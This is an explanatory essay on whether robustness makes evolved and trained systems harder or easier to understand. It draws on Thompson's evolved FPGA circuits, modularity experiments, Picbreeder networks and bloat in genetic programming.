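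Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, give a reason why evolution might avoid the digital abstraction. Some designers treat analog components as perfect digital gates because this greatly reduces the number of designs they have to consider, but they give up behaviour that the components could otherwise provide. An evolutionary search can use that behaviour because it judges a circuit by what it does, not how it does it. The people running the search can also add a preference for simplicity. Gordon and Bentley describe evolved pattern-recognition circuits that generalized robustly because the engineers favoured short descriptions.

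Some searches favour simple outcomes even when simplicity brings no fitness advantage. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from 16 square tiles. All 13,079,255 possible shapes had the same fitness, yet the 17 most symmetric, about one in a million, made up roughly 30% of the shapes that took over their populations. A symmetric shape repeats the same few connections, so its genome has to specify less. The rest of the genome can vary freely, so many more genomes produce the shape and random mutation finds it more often. In general, the probability of an outcome p is at most about 2^(−aK(p) − b), where K(p) is the length of its shortest description and a and b are constants for the system. Johnston and colleagues also cite work showing a similar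 bias towards simple outputs in neural networks.

The same reasoning connects simplicity to damage robustness. If much of a genome can vary without affecting the outcome, many mutations will be neutral. *Emergence* (2025), a review, quotes Johnston and colleagues as saying that simpler outcomes tend to be more robust to mutation. But a genome that produces a simple outcome need not be simple itself. The part that varies freely may be full of meaningless instructions, which an investigator would still have to separate from the few that matter. A neural network with a simple output could be hard to read for the same reason.

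*Robustness as an Evolutionary Principle* describes simulated networks of on-off genes that evolved under selection for robustness alone. The networks became more tolerant of mutations, and their patterns of gene activity became simpler, with large groups of genes that never changed state. This fits the view, but the networks had no other task, and without one, keeping most genes permanently on or off is an easy way to be both robust and simple. Evolved digital circuits are a better test because they did have a task. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* reports that selection in these circuits favoured simple ones that were highly robust to mutation.

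For learned systems, the view makes separate predictions about condition robustness and damage robustness. Among systems that perform equally well, those trained in more varied conditions should behave in ways that are easier to predict from a standard abstraction. The circuit evolved to work in many conditions, bacteria that adapt reliably to chemical signals, and adversarially trained networks all provide evidence on whether robustness makes mechanisms simpler. Such systems would count against the view if they used a separate mechanism for each condition or relied on physical details that no standard abstraction includes.

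If robust systems are easier to understand, training a system to withstand damage should produce clearer modules, or spare parts so alike that one description covers them all. On the redundancy view, the same training should produce larger circuits and parts whose roles are harder to name. Spare parts that each mix several jobs in different proportions would favour the redundancy view, because an investigator would have to work out each one separately.

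## The view that opacity comes from the search process

A third view is that learned systems are hard to understand because of how evolution and training find them, whether or not they are robust. Both processes keep whatever scores well, and the score usually depends only on behaviour, so nothing favours a mechanism that people can follow. The evidence is mostly about robustness to damage and one kind of legibility, namely whether a system's parts have roles that people can name.

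### Why designers need structure and searches do not

Thompson made this argument about his evolved tone circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, and would have to consider them all at every stage. Since that is impractical, designers break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. An evolutionary search does not need these restrictions because it judges circuits only by how well they work. Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked modules, because the way the genome described circuits did not favour them.

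This shows that a search can succeed without legible mechanisms, but not that it will usually miss them. It will usually miss them only if most of the mechanisms that score well are hard to follow. A small example suggests why they might be. Suppose a network receives two different positive numbers, a and b, and has to reproduce them at two outputs after passing them through some hidden units. One hidden unit could carry a and another b. But the units could also carry a + b and a − b, because half the sum of these is a and half their difference is b. Almost any other pair of mixtures would also work, and all of them would get the same score if it were based on the outputs. A search that starts from random weights and stops at the first perfect solution will almost certainly find a mixture.

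| What the hidden units carry | Connections | Outputs still correct after losing any one unit |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| a + b, a − b | 8 | 0 of 2 |
| a, a, b, b (each output takes the larger of its two inputs) | 8 | 2 of 2 |

Both networks have eight connections, but the mixed one is harder to read and more fragile than the one with duplicates. If searches often produce networks like the mixed one, redundancy cannot be the main source of opacity.

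Johnston and colleagues' finding that simulated evolution is biased towards simplicity does not rule this out, because it concerned the shapes that evolved, not the genomes that produced them.

### Changing goals and costly connections

If opacity comes from what the search rewards, changing the rewards should change how opaque the resulting system is. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that simulated networks evolved modules when their goal kept changing but its subproblems stayed the same. In one task, the input was a "retina" of eight pixels, divided into left and right halves that could each contain a pattern defined as an object. The goal switched between reporting whether both halves contained an object and reporting whether at least one did. A network that detects left and right objects in separate groups of units can switch goals by changing only the step that combines the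 two answers. A network that mixes the two sides together probably needs more changes.

Networks that evolved under a constant goal were not modular and adapted more slowly to new goals. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later reproduced the effect in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also offers a possible explanation for why changing goals can speed up evolution.

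These results complicate the idea that rewarding only behaviour leads to opacity, because the score still depended only on behaviour. Modules helped because the desired behaviour kept changing. But according to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, this effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. In the gene-network simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating between targets did not increase modularity under any combination of settings. Changing goals may not be necessary either, since *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise when one genome has to produce new patterns of gene activity in some conditions while keeping its old patterns in others.

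Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a more direct pressure. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on a constant version of the retina task, in which networks had to decide whether there were objects on both sides. In 50 trials, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible pixel patterns that a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. Connection cost counted only 25% of the time, so performance mattered more.

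They measured modularity with a score called Q. To calculate it, a program divides the network into the most distinct groups it can find, then subtracts the share of connections expected to fall inside groups by chance from the share that actually do. A network of two equal halves with no connections between them scores 0.5 when divided into those halves, because all its connections are inside groups and chance would put half of them there.

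Clune and colleagues measured adaptation by taking networks that already performed perfectly and switching them to the other goal. The table gives medians for Q, performance and adaptation.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
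| Trials with one unit that solved the left side and one that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The cost also made perfect networks easier to find. For the "both sides" goal, getting 50 perfect networks took 110 trials with the cost and 320 without it.

To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout this range, including many with tangled, high-cost connections, so selection for performance alone did not favour modules. Among the perfect networks with lower costs, however, modularity tended to rise as cost fell. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not have the same effect, nor did making mutations that removed connections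 ten times as common as mutations that added them. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that a connection cost also produced modules within modules. Without the cost, these did not evolve even when the task had that structure.

A high Q does not guarantee that people can say what each module does. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. The units that solved one side of the retina are better evidence of legibility, because each had a role a person could state. Clune and colleagues say that such modules make evolved networks easier to understand, but they measured the networks' structure, not how well anyone understood them.

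Quick adaptation to a new goal also does not show that a network can survive damage. The networks evolved with a connection cost had fewer units and connections, and the cost also penalises spares. In the example with a and b, it would favour the four-connection network, which is easier to read than the mixed one but cannot lose a unit without losing an output. By removing spares, a connection cost could therefore make a network both more legible and less robust to damage, even if legibility itself does not reduce robustness.

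### Networks with the same output and different internal order

Comparing networks that behave alike can show more directly how much the search matters. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents and received a new set made by mutating them. A small neural network produced each picture by computing every pixel's colour from the pixel's position and distance from the centre. Because these are the only inputs, each hidden unit's activation across all the pixels can also be drawn as a picture, so a person can see everything the unit does.

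One of the best-known pictures is a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took the layout of the network that draws it, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two outputs look the same. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity several times, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

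Changing one weight at a time had different effects in the two networks. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Bred and trained versions of a butterfly and an apple differed in similar ways, and one weight in the bred apple only swung the stem.

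Changing a weight is a kind of damage, so the more legible networks also seem to be more robust. However, this depends on what counts as preserving function. A skull with a taller mouth is still a skull, but it no longer matches the original picture, so a pixel-matching score might show no advantage for the bred network. The comparison was also visual and did not measure how much damage each network could withstand.

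Even so, the trained skull is hard to explain on the redundancy view. The network draws the skull's two sides with largely separate computations, so it stores much of the same information twice. Neither computation can back up the other, because each draws a different side. This kind of repetition makes the network longer to describe without making it more robust.

The results also count against a simple version of the argument about rewards, because Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures by how they looked and so did not directly reward orderly mechanisms either. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of discoveries mattered. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull, and later pictures built on it. People may also prefer symmetrical pictures, which would reward regularity indirectly. The breeding software also started with very small networks and added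 parts gradually, which may have helped.

In an earlier experiment, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to re-evolve six Picbreeder images with the same software, but with a program selecting for resemblance to the target in place of human choices. The search reproduced the simpler images only with much larger networks and failed to reproduce the more complex ones. The skull had originally taken 74 generations, through ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which a search for a skull would probably have discarded. The disorder in the trained networks is therefore unlikely to come only from using gradients instead of evolution, and aiming at a fixed target may matter more.

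### Objections to the comparison

Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper, and its main evidence comes from three pictures. Its evidence about large language models is much less direct. For example, they report that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the two sums. Its successor, GPT-4, did not make this mistake. That could mean the mechanisms had merged, or only that more training had fixed the error without merging them.

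The trained networks might also have an order that is not visible in single units. In the example with a and b, adding and subtracting the mixed units would recover the original numbers. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained skull network using the combinations of units along which its activations varied most. It looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the bred one. They then changed random combinations of weights, a test that does not depend on how the units are described, and the trained network again produced meaningless distortions. These results make a hidden order less likely, though they did not try every possible combination.

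Another problem is that the networks differed in more than the search process. Gradient training got stuck on the bred skull's original sparse layout, so Kumar and colleagues converted it into one in which every unit could connect to every unit in the next layer. Many of these connections were zero in the bred network, while the trained one started with random weights on all of them. Some of the trained network's disorder may therefore come from its many active connections. A trained network with equally few connections would be a fairer comparison.

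Training on more data might also help, since representing symmetry once might be easier for a network that had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge.

If the trained networks are as disordered as they appear, ordinary testing would not reveal it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them.

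### Whether structure has a price

If opacity comes from the search process, adding a pressure for structure should make a system more legible, but its damage robustness could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether that pressure also removes spare parts. On the redundancy view, legibility gained this way should reduce damage robustness. On the view that robust systems are easier to understand, both should rise.

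Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added such a pressure to gradient training. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and trained the first to do its task while keeping those activations easy to compress. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave nearly the same output as ordinary training, but the activations followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. Lehman and Stanley, two members of the team, also worked on the 2025 paper, which suggested that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might be necessary for this kind of order. The new results suggest that gradient training can produce at least some of it.

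The team also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to divide whole numbers modulo 97. Networks often learn the training examples in this task long before they can solve new ones. In one run with a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer learned the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new ones. Adding the pressure to the weight penalty cut the median number of steps needed to reach that accuracy to about a twelfth. Without the weight penalty, the pressure cut the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures do not include training the second network.

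This is good evidence that a pressure for regularity need not harm performance, but it doesn't show how that pressure affects robustness to damage. Activations may also be regular without being legible. Kumar and colleagues had warned that the most compressed way to draw a skull might not separate its eyes from its jaw.

Critics of the third view can reply that any added constraint may lead to a worse design. The best network that meets a constraint can never score higher than the best network overall. Thompson also thought it reasonable to claim that his unconstrained circuit used much less silicon than a human design would. Clune and colleagues accept that the best possible non-modular designs usually outperform the best modular ones, but they point out that this applies only to optimal designs, which searches often fail to find. In their experiment, the search found better networks with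 the constraint than without it.

A useful experiment would separate the effect of legibility on robustness from the effect of adding any constraint. It could compare three groups of networks that have the same number of connections and perform equally well. One group would evolve without a further constraint, another with a reward for modules, and the third with a reward for matching an arbitrary, tangled wiring pattern. If both rewards reduced robustness to damage by the same amount, the loss would probably come from adding a constraint. If only the reward for modules reduced it, legibility itself would seem to reduce robustness.

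The experimenters would also need to repeat the comparison with some units disabled at random during evolution, so that selection would favor networks with spare units. If the networks rewarded for modules then withstood damage as well as the others and were still easier to read, the trade-off would be avoidable, at least for that task.

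## What evolved FPGA circuits show

Thompson's tone circuit is probably the best-known evolved system that nobody has fully explained. In *Evolutionary Computing Via FPGAs*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, fm6 wrote that "the scary part" was that Thompson could not say exactly how his own chip worked. The circuit worked only in conditions close to those in which it evolved, which suggests that opacity does not always come from robustness. Thompson later evolved circuits to work in a wider range of conditions, and at least one of them was easier to describe in standard terms.

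### How Thompson evolved the circuit

The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a user can turn into many different circuits by writing bits to its memory. The chip is made of small components called cells, and the bits determine what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 cells on a Xilinx XC6216. A string of 1,800 bits configured that corner and served as the circuit's genome.

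The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 milliseconds, roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

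The search started from 50 random strings. To score a string, a computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and integrated the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the reading for burst t, the score was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts)|

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ slightly so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero. Even a small difference between the average outputs for the two tones raised the score. Thompson considered this important because his earlier experiments, in which he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed.

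The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. Higher-ranked strings produced more of the other 49 offspring, which carried an average of 2.7 mutations each. The best of the random circuits held its output at 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was copying its input, and by generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to the tones. The output looked right on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

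During evolution, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The experiment did not enforce the rules of digital design, and without those rules the cells are amplifiers whose voltages vary continuously.

### A small core and a narrow range

Thompson first traced the wiring to find out which cells mattered, and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then used a form of ablation called clamping, which fixes a cell's output at 0 or 1. A program clamped a cell chosen at random, retested the circuit, and left the clamp in place unless performance fell. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect individually, although clamping all of them made a noticeable difference. Thompson checked these cells himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He eventually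 clamped 68 of the 100 cells at once without affecting the circuit's behaviour, leaving a working core of 32.

Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Clamping others caused stray pulses or a slower response. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

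Most of the 68 other cells probably had no function. But the search could not rule out spares, because clamping cells one after another leaves only one of any two duplicates in the core. To find duplicates, Thompson would have had to clamp each core cell while the other 68 cells were still active, and he did not report doing so. The circuit's full robustness to damage is therefore unknown.

Thompson suggested a link between tolerance of mutations and the small size of the core. Evolutionary searches like his can favour circuits that mutations rarely harm. A mutation that affects only an idle cell does no harm, so a circuit can become more tolerant by using fewer cells. If this happened, selection for one kind of robustness to damage made the circuit smaller, and so more legible by that measure, without requiring spare parts.

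The circuit's condition robustness was poor. At about 31 °C, the output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. The 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones were well clear of these limits, but the limits shifted with temperature. When Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip and its case reached 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the case fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had encountered during evolution, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more.

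Thompson also moved the final population to a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had fully recovered. When Thompson moved this population back, the best circuit again got worse and another one worked perfectly. The population was more robust than any one circuit in it. Gordon and Bentley describe later work in which Paul Layzell, a colleague of Thompson's, found the same pattern with faults: after a fault disabled the best circuit, another member of the population sometimes still worked because it carried remnants of an older, different design.

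### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and Layzell spent months analysing the circuit and, as Gordon and Bentley report, called it "bizarre". Their analysis, published in 1999, was partly meant to check whether the circuit would keep working over time. Each test during evolution had lasted only five seconds. Some circuits with loops behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, which such a short test would probably miss.

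They began by redrawing the 32-cell core as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, temporarily assuming that every cell behaved like one. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with loops that could carry a gate's output back to its own input. Digital designers allow such loops only under the control of a clock or something similar, so the diagram was unlikely to explain everything. But it did help predict how the circuit would behave when its input was high. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, and with the circuit's input high, gates of this sort broke every loop in A and B. Both parts should therefore settle within 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the input fell. The loop in C, which supplies the output, should also hold steady.

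Tests on the chip confirmed this but made the circuit more puzzling. The output changed only just after the input fell, and it depended on how long the input had been high. It went high after a single short pulse, such as the 50-microsecond pulses of the 10 kHz wave, and low after a 500-microsecond pulse, as in the 1 kHz wave. The circuit reached the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling. The length of the pulse therefore affected the output even though the circuit seemed completely inactive during the pulse.

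Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time. This sometimes disrupted the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and none of these signals changed during a pulse. They then built a detector from two spare cells to catch signals too brief to measure at a pin, and it detected none.

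They also tried to reproduce the circuit by simulating it in PSpice, a widely used program, with many combinations of delays and stray capacitances, and by building it from separate chips. The simulation settled as quickly as the logic diagram predicted, but neither it nor the rebuilt circuit could distinguish the tones.

The circuit's earliest ancestor that responded to frequency kept its output low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The diagram therefore did not show what made the later circuit respond to frequency.

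Thompson and Layzell could eventually explain how the circuit produced a steady output. When the input falls, part A starts to oscillate from a state that depends on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C convert the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a high or low output, which the loop in C then maintains. This requires precise delays on the signals from A. The unconnected cells are on or next to the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in a simulation of this stage had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

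They could not explain how the pulse's length sets A's starting state. This step measures time, which is the hardest part of the task. They ruled out most possible causes, including circulating signals and heat from the circuit itself, and guessed that an unknown capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Even so, they could answer their practical question. Whenever the input goes high, it forces all the gates into the same fixed state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up in the circuit's activity over many cycles. An engineer can check this without understanding how the circuit measures time, which makes it a good example of auditability without full legibility. But the argument covers only the states of the gates. The unexplained effect develops while the gates are still, so resetting them might not remove it. Thompson and Layzell did find that the circuit recognised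 a single pulse with only 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, which is some evidence that little carries over from earlier pulses. The reset also does not protect against temperature changes or ageing.

This circuit is a counterexample to the claim that redundancy is the only source of opacity. Ablation showed that the unconnected cells mattered, even though the wiring suggested that they could not, so redundancy was not hiding their role. The circuit was hard to understand because the standard digital abstraction leaves out a physical effect on which it depends. One would expect such a dependence in a circuit that had to work on only one chip in nearly constant conditions.

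### Circuits evolved in many conditions

The obvious remedy was to vary the conditions during evolution. Thompson had planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. According to Gordon and Bentley's summary, he used five chips in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998).

He first listed what could disrupt the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then further evolved the final population from the original experiment on the five chips, which he kept at the limits of the range of conditions he wanted the circuits to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Gordon and Bentley note that success at these limits did not guarantee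 success throughout the range. The experiment shows that selection can increase condition robustness, but it does not show whether the circuits became easier to understand.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, set the same task but also offered the circuits a 6 MHz clock signal. Each cell could use the clock or ignore it. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a Portuguese-language study of the experiment, explain how the search worked. It started from a circuit that a random search had found, and made each new variant with three mutations. A test ran every variant on four chips with different temperatures, power supplies and manufacturing origins, using a different region of each chip. The score was

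F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

where each E is the difference between one chip's average outputs for the two tones, minus a penalty for unwanted switching. Because only the worst chip counted, a circuit could not make up for failing on one chip by exploiting the peculiarities of another.

The final circuit worked on all the chips and in all the conditions that Thompson and Layzell tried. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output, and cooling to −50 °C did not affect it. Its one weakness was that the output took several cycles to respond to a new tone, when the ideal was half a cycle.

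It was also much easier to simulate. PSpice, which had never reproduced the original tone discriminator's behaviour, reproduced this circuit's using purely digital signals and an estimate of each component's delay. Silva and Floriano report that the simulation needed no fine tuning, although it ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip. According to Gordon and Bentley, the simulated circuit behaved exactly like the real one. The more robust circuit was therefore more legible by the strictest measure, which is whether a standard abstraction predicts behaviour.

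People could also describe the circuit's central mechanism, an oscillator made of only three cells that switches a different number of times for each tone. An odd number of switches leaves it in the opposite state, and an even number returns it to its starting state. On its own, the oscillator would produce a constant output for one tone and an output that alternates every cycle for the other. The remaining cells correct the alternation by feeding a delayed signal back to the oscillator.

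The circuit still differs from human designs. The simulation showed many transient signals, brief changes that designers usually keep from affecting the result. It also identified one cell in which a signal could change too close to a clock tick for the output to be certain. Silva and Floriano conclude that nobody yet fully understands the circuit's behaviour. Gordon and Bentley report Thompson's hypothesis that evolution can find circuits that are digital, and therefore robust, but outside the range that people design.

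The comparison between the first and last of these circuits is suggestive, but they differed in more than the variety of conditions:

| | Clock offered | Conditions during evolution | Condition robustness | Digital simulation reproduces the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tone discriminator | No | One chip, 10-degree range | Low | No |
| Further evolution in 1998 | No | Five chips at the limits of the range | Some, in four of five cases | Not reported |
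| Circuit from 2000 | Yes, optional | Four chips in different conditions | High | Yes |

A clock could explain much of the difference. The original circuit could measure time only by the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature, whereas the clock signal came from an external crystal that all the chips shared. With a reliable clock, a circuit evolved on a single chip might also have been digital. But no circuit had to use the clock, and selection for robustness may be why this one did. Separating these explanations would require a circuit evolved with a clock on one chip, and a successful simulation of a circuit evolved without a clock on several chips.

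If the varied conditions made the last circuit more digital, their effect resembled that of the changing goals in Kashtan and Alon's simulations, where modules evolved even though the score depended only on behaviour.

These examples do not show how often evolved hardware is opaque. People spent months analyzing the tone discriminator partly because it was so strange, and few would have written about an evolved circuit that any engineer could read. Sekanina (2005) concludes in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* that people generally do not understand how and why evolved systems compute. But Gordon and Bentley consider many evolved circuits easier to understand than neural networks, particularly circuits without loops.

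### A robot controller that tolerated memory faults

An earlier experiment provides better evidence about damage. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, evolved a controller that kept a two-wheeled robot away from the walls of a small arena. Two sonars, one pointing left and one right, fed their echoes straight into the controller. The controller had 32 bits of memory and switched the two motors on and off directly.

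The memory held two tables of 16 entries. Each table gave the next value of one signal for every combination of four inputs, two from the sonars and two fed back from the controller itself. The genome specified the 32 entries, the speed of a clock, and whether each signal waited for the clock or passed straight through. For convenience, the robot's wheels spun in the air during evolution while a computer simulated its movement and supplied artificial echoes. After 35 generations, the controller worked well in this simulation and in the real arena.

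Thompson and colleagues then reversed each of the 32 memory bits in turn, to imitate a bit stuck at the wrong value, and ran the robot 16 times with each fault. The robot was quite robust to these faults. When they made one of the more harmful faults permanent and continued the evolution, the population's performance fell at first but recovered within ten generations.

The controller had no obvious spare parts. Thompson suggests in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* that evolution can produce systems that are inherently insensitive to faults, whereas engineers usually rely on redundancy. Mutating a memory entry has the same effect as a stuck bit. Because mutations keep altering the offspring of the best genomes, a population tends to settle on genomes in which a single change usually does little harm. In some abstract simulations, evolved solutions were on average 10% less sensitive to mutation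 than equally good ones found by exhaustive search.

The controller's structure could also explain its tolerance. A stuck bit changes the response to only one of 16 combinations of signals, so the fault may hardly matter if that combination is rare. Thompson and colleagues did not know how much of the tolerance came from evolution and how much from this structure. The best test would compare the evolved controller with equally good ones made by other methods, but Gordon and Bentley explain that no other method could easily produce them.

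The controller is robust to damage and very small, but its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it an awkward case for any simple account of legibility. A diagram with only four states describes it, one for each combination of the two motors being on or off. Yet Thompson and colleagues wrote that it would have been very difficult to predict the robot's behaviour from this diagram. The behaviour also depends on the exact timing of the echoes, which depend on where the robot has just moved. Because the difficulty comes from timing and feedback through the environment, removing a spare part would not reduce it.

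In three runs where every signal had to wait for the clock, as in conventional design, evolution never produced a successful controller. Three runs with no clocked signals produced controllers that avoided walls, but they performed much worse than controllers that mixed clocked and unclocked signals. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a constraint that makes a circuit easier to analyse can sometimes make a good solution harder to find.

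The same paper describes a simulated circuit that was fragile for a simpler reason. Thompson and colleagues gave each of 100 logic gates a fixed random delay between 1 and 5 nanoseconds and evolved connections that would make the network oscillate slowly. After 40 generations, its output was about 4,500 times slower than that of the best random network. They could explain how it worked. Signals of slightly different frequencies combined to produce a much lower one, as two notes slightly out of tune produce a slow beat. But when they assigned new random delays, the network performed no better than a random one. The delays had stayed the same throughout evolution, so there had been no selection for networks that could tolerate different ones.

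### The revival on modern chips

Work on circuits like Thompson's largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, because manufacturers of newer chips kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret. Engineers later worked out the format for the Lattice iCE40, an inexpensive chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used 96 cells of this chip to evolve clockless circuits. They evolved an oscillator that produced pulses at a chosen rate, but had not yet reproduced Thompson's tone discriminator.

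The oscillator was at least as sensitive to its surroundings as Thompson's circuit. On two other chips of the same model it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, though the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration to 7 °C, the circuit worked only once the chip had warmed for several minutes. Even in normal conditions its frequency could be wrong by as much as 100 Hz.

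Whitley and colleagues also designed an oscillator by hand, connecting the cells in a simple ring, and ran it on four chips. Unlike the evolved oscillator, it kept oscillating on every chip. But its frequency depended on the speed of the chip, ranging from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6%. A circuit can therefore be sensitive to conditions even when its mechanism is easy to describe.

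The 2021 experiments therefore support Thompson's finding that circuits evolved on one chip can be fragile, but they add little about opacity, because Whitley and colleagues did not analyse how their evolved oscillator worked. Their published code makes larger comparisons possible, though time is the main obstacle. Loading a circuit onto the chip takes about 3.5 seconds, so a run with as many candidates as Thompson's would need about ten days for loading alone. Whitley and colleagues could not speed up a run by dividing the candidates among several chips, because the chips behave differently. Those differences would help in evolving robust circuits, because each candidate would have to work on every chip.

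## Genetic programming and simulated logic circuits

Thompson suggested that his tone circuit had a small working core because mutations to idle cells do no harm. Evolved programs and simulated circuits are better for testing this idea, since a computer can try huge numbers of mutations and trace how far each one's effects spread. Some of these systems tolerate almost any mutation, and most of that tolerance does not come from spare parts. They can look impossible to read, partly because much of their code does nothing.

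### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming evolves computer programs. In one common form, each program is a tree. Its leaves are inputs and constants, each function uses the values from the branches below it, and the function at the top, called the root, produces the output. The program x × (y + 2) has a multiplication at its root, with x on one branch and an addition on the other. The search starts from random trees and makes new ones by crossover, which replaces a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a branch from another, and by mutation, which replaces a branch with a new random one.

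Programs that evolve this way usually become much longer without working any better, which researchers call bloat. Most of the extra code is inactive. In y + (x − x), for example, the bracket always equals 0. A reader would notice that immediately, but could easily miss two long branches that cancel each other out.

Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, argue that inactive code spreads because it shields working code from crossover. If crossover hits a random point in a program, a program with more inactive code is less likely to lose something it needs. They estimate a program's share of the next generation as

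P′ ≈ P × (f / f̄) × (1 − p_c × (Cₑ / Cₐ) × p_d)

P is the program's present share, f is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. Cₑ is the length of its working code and Cₐ is its total length. The program undergoes crossover with probability p_c, and a crossover that hits working code does harm with probability p_d. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8:

| Program | Working length | Total length | Fitness relative to average | P′ / P |
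|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 40 | 1 | 0.64 |
| With inactive code added | 20 | 200 | 1 | 0.93 |
| With half the working code removed | 10 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

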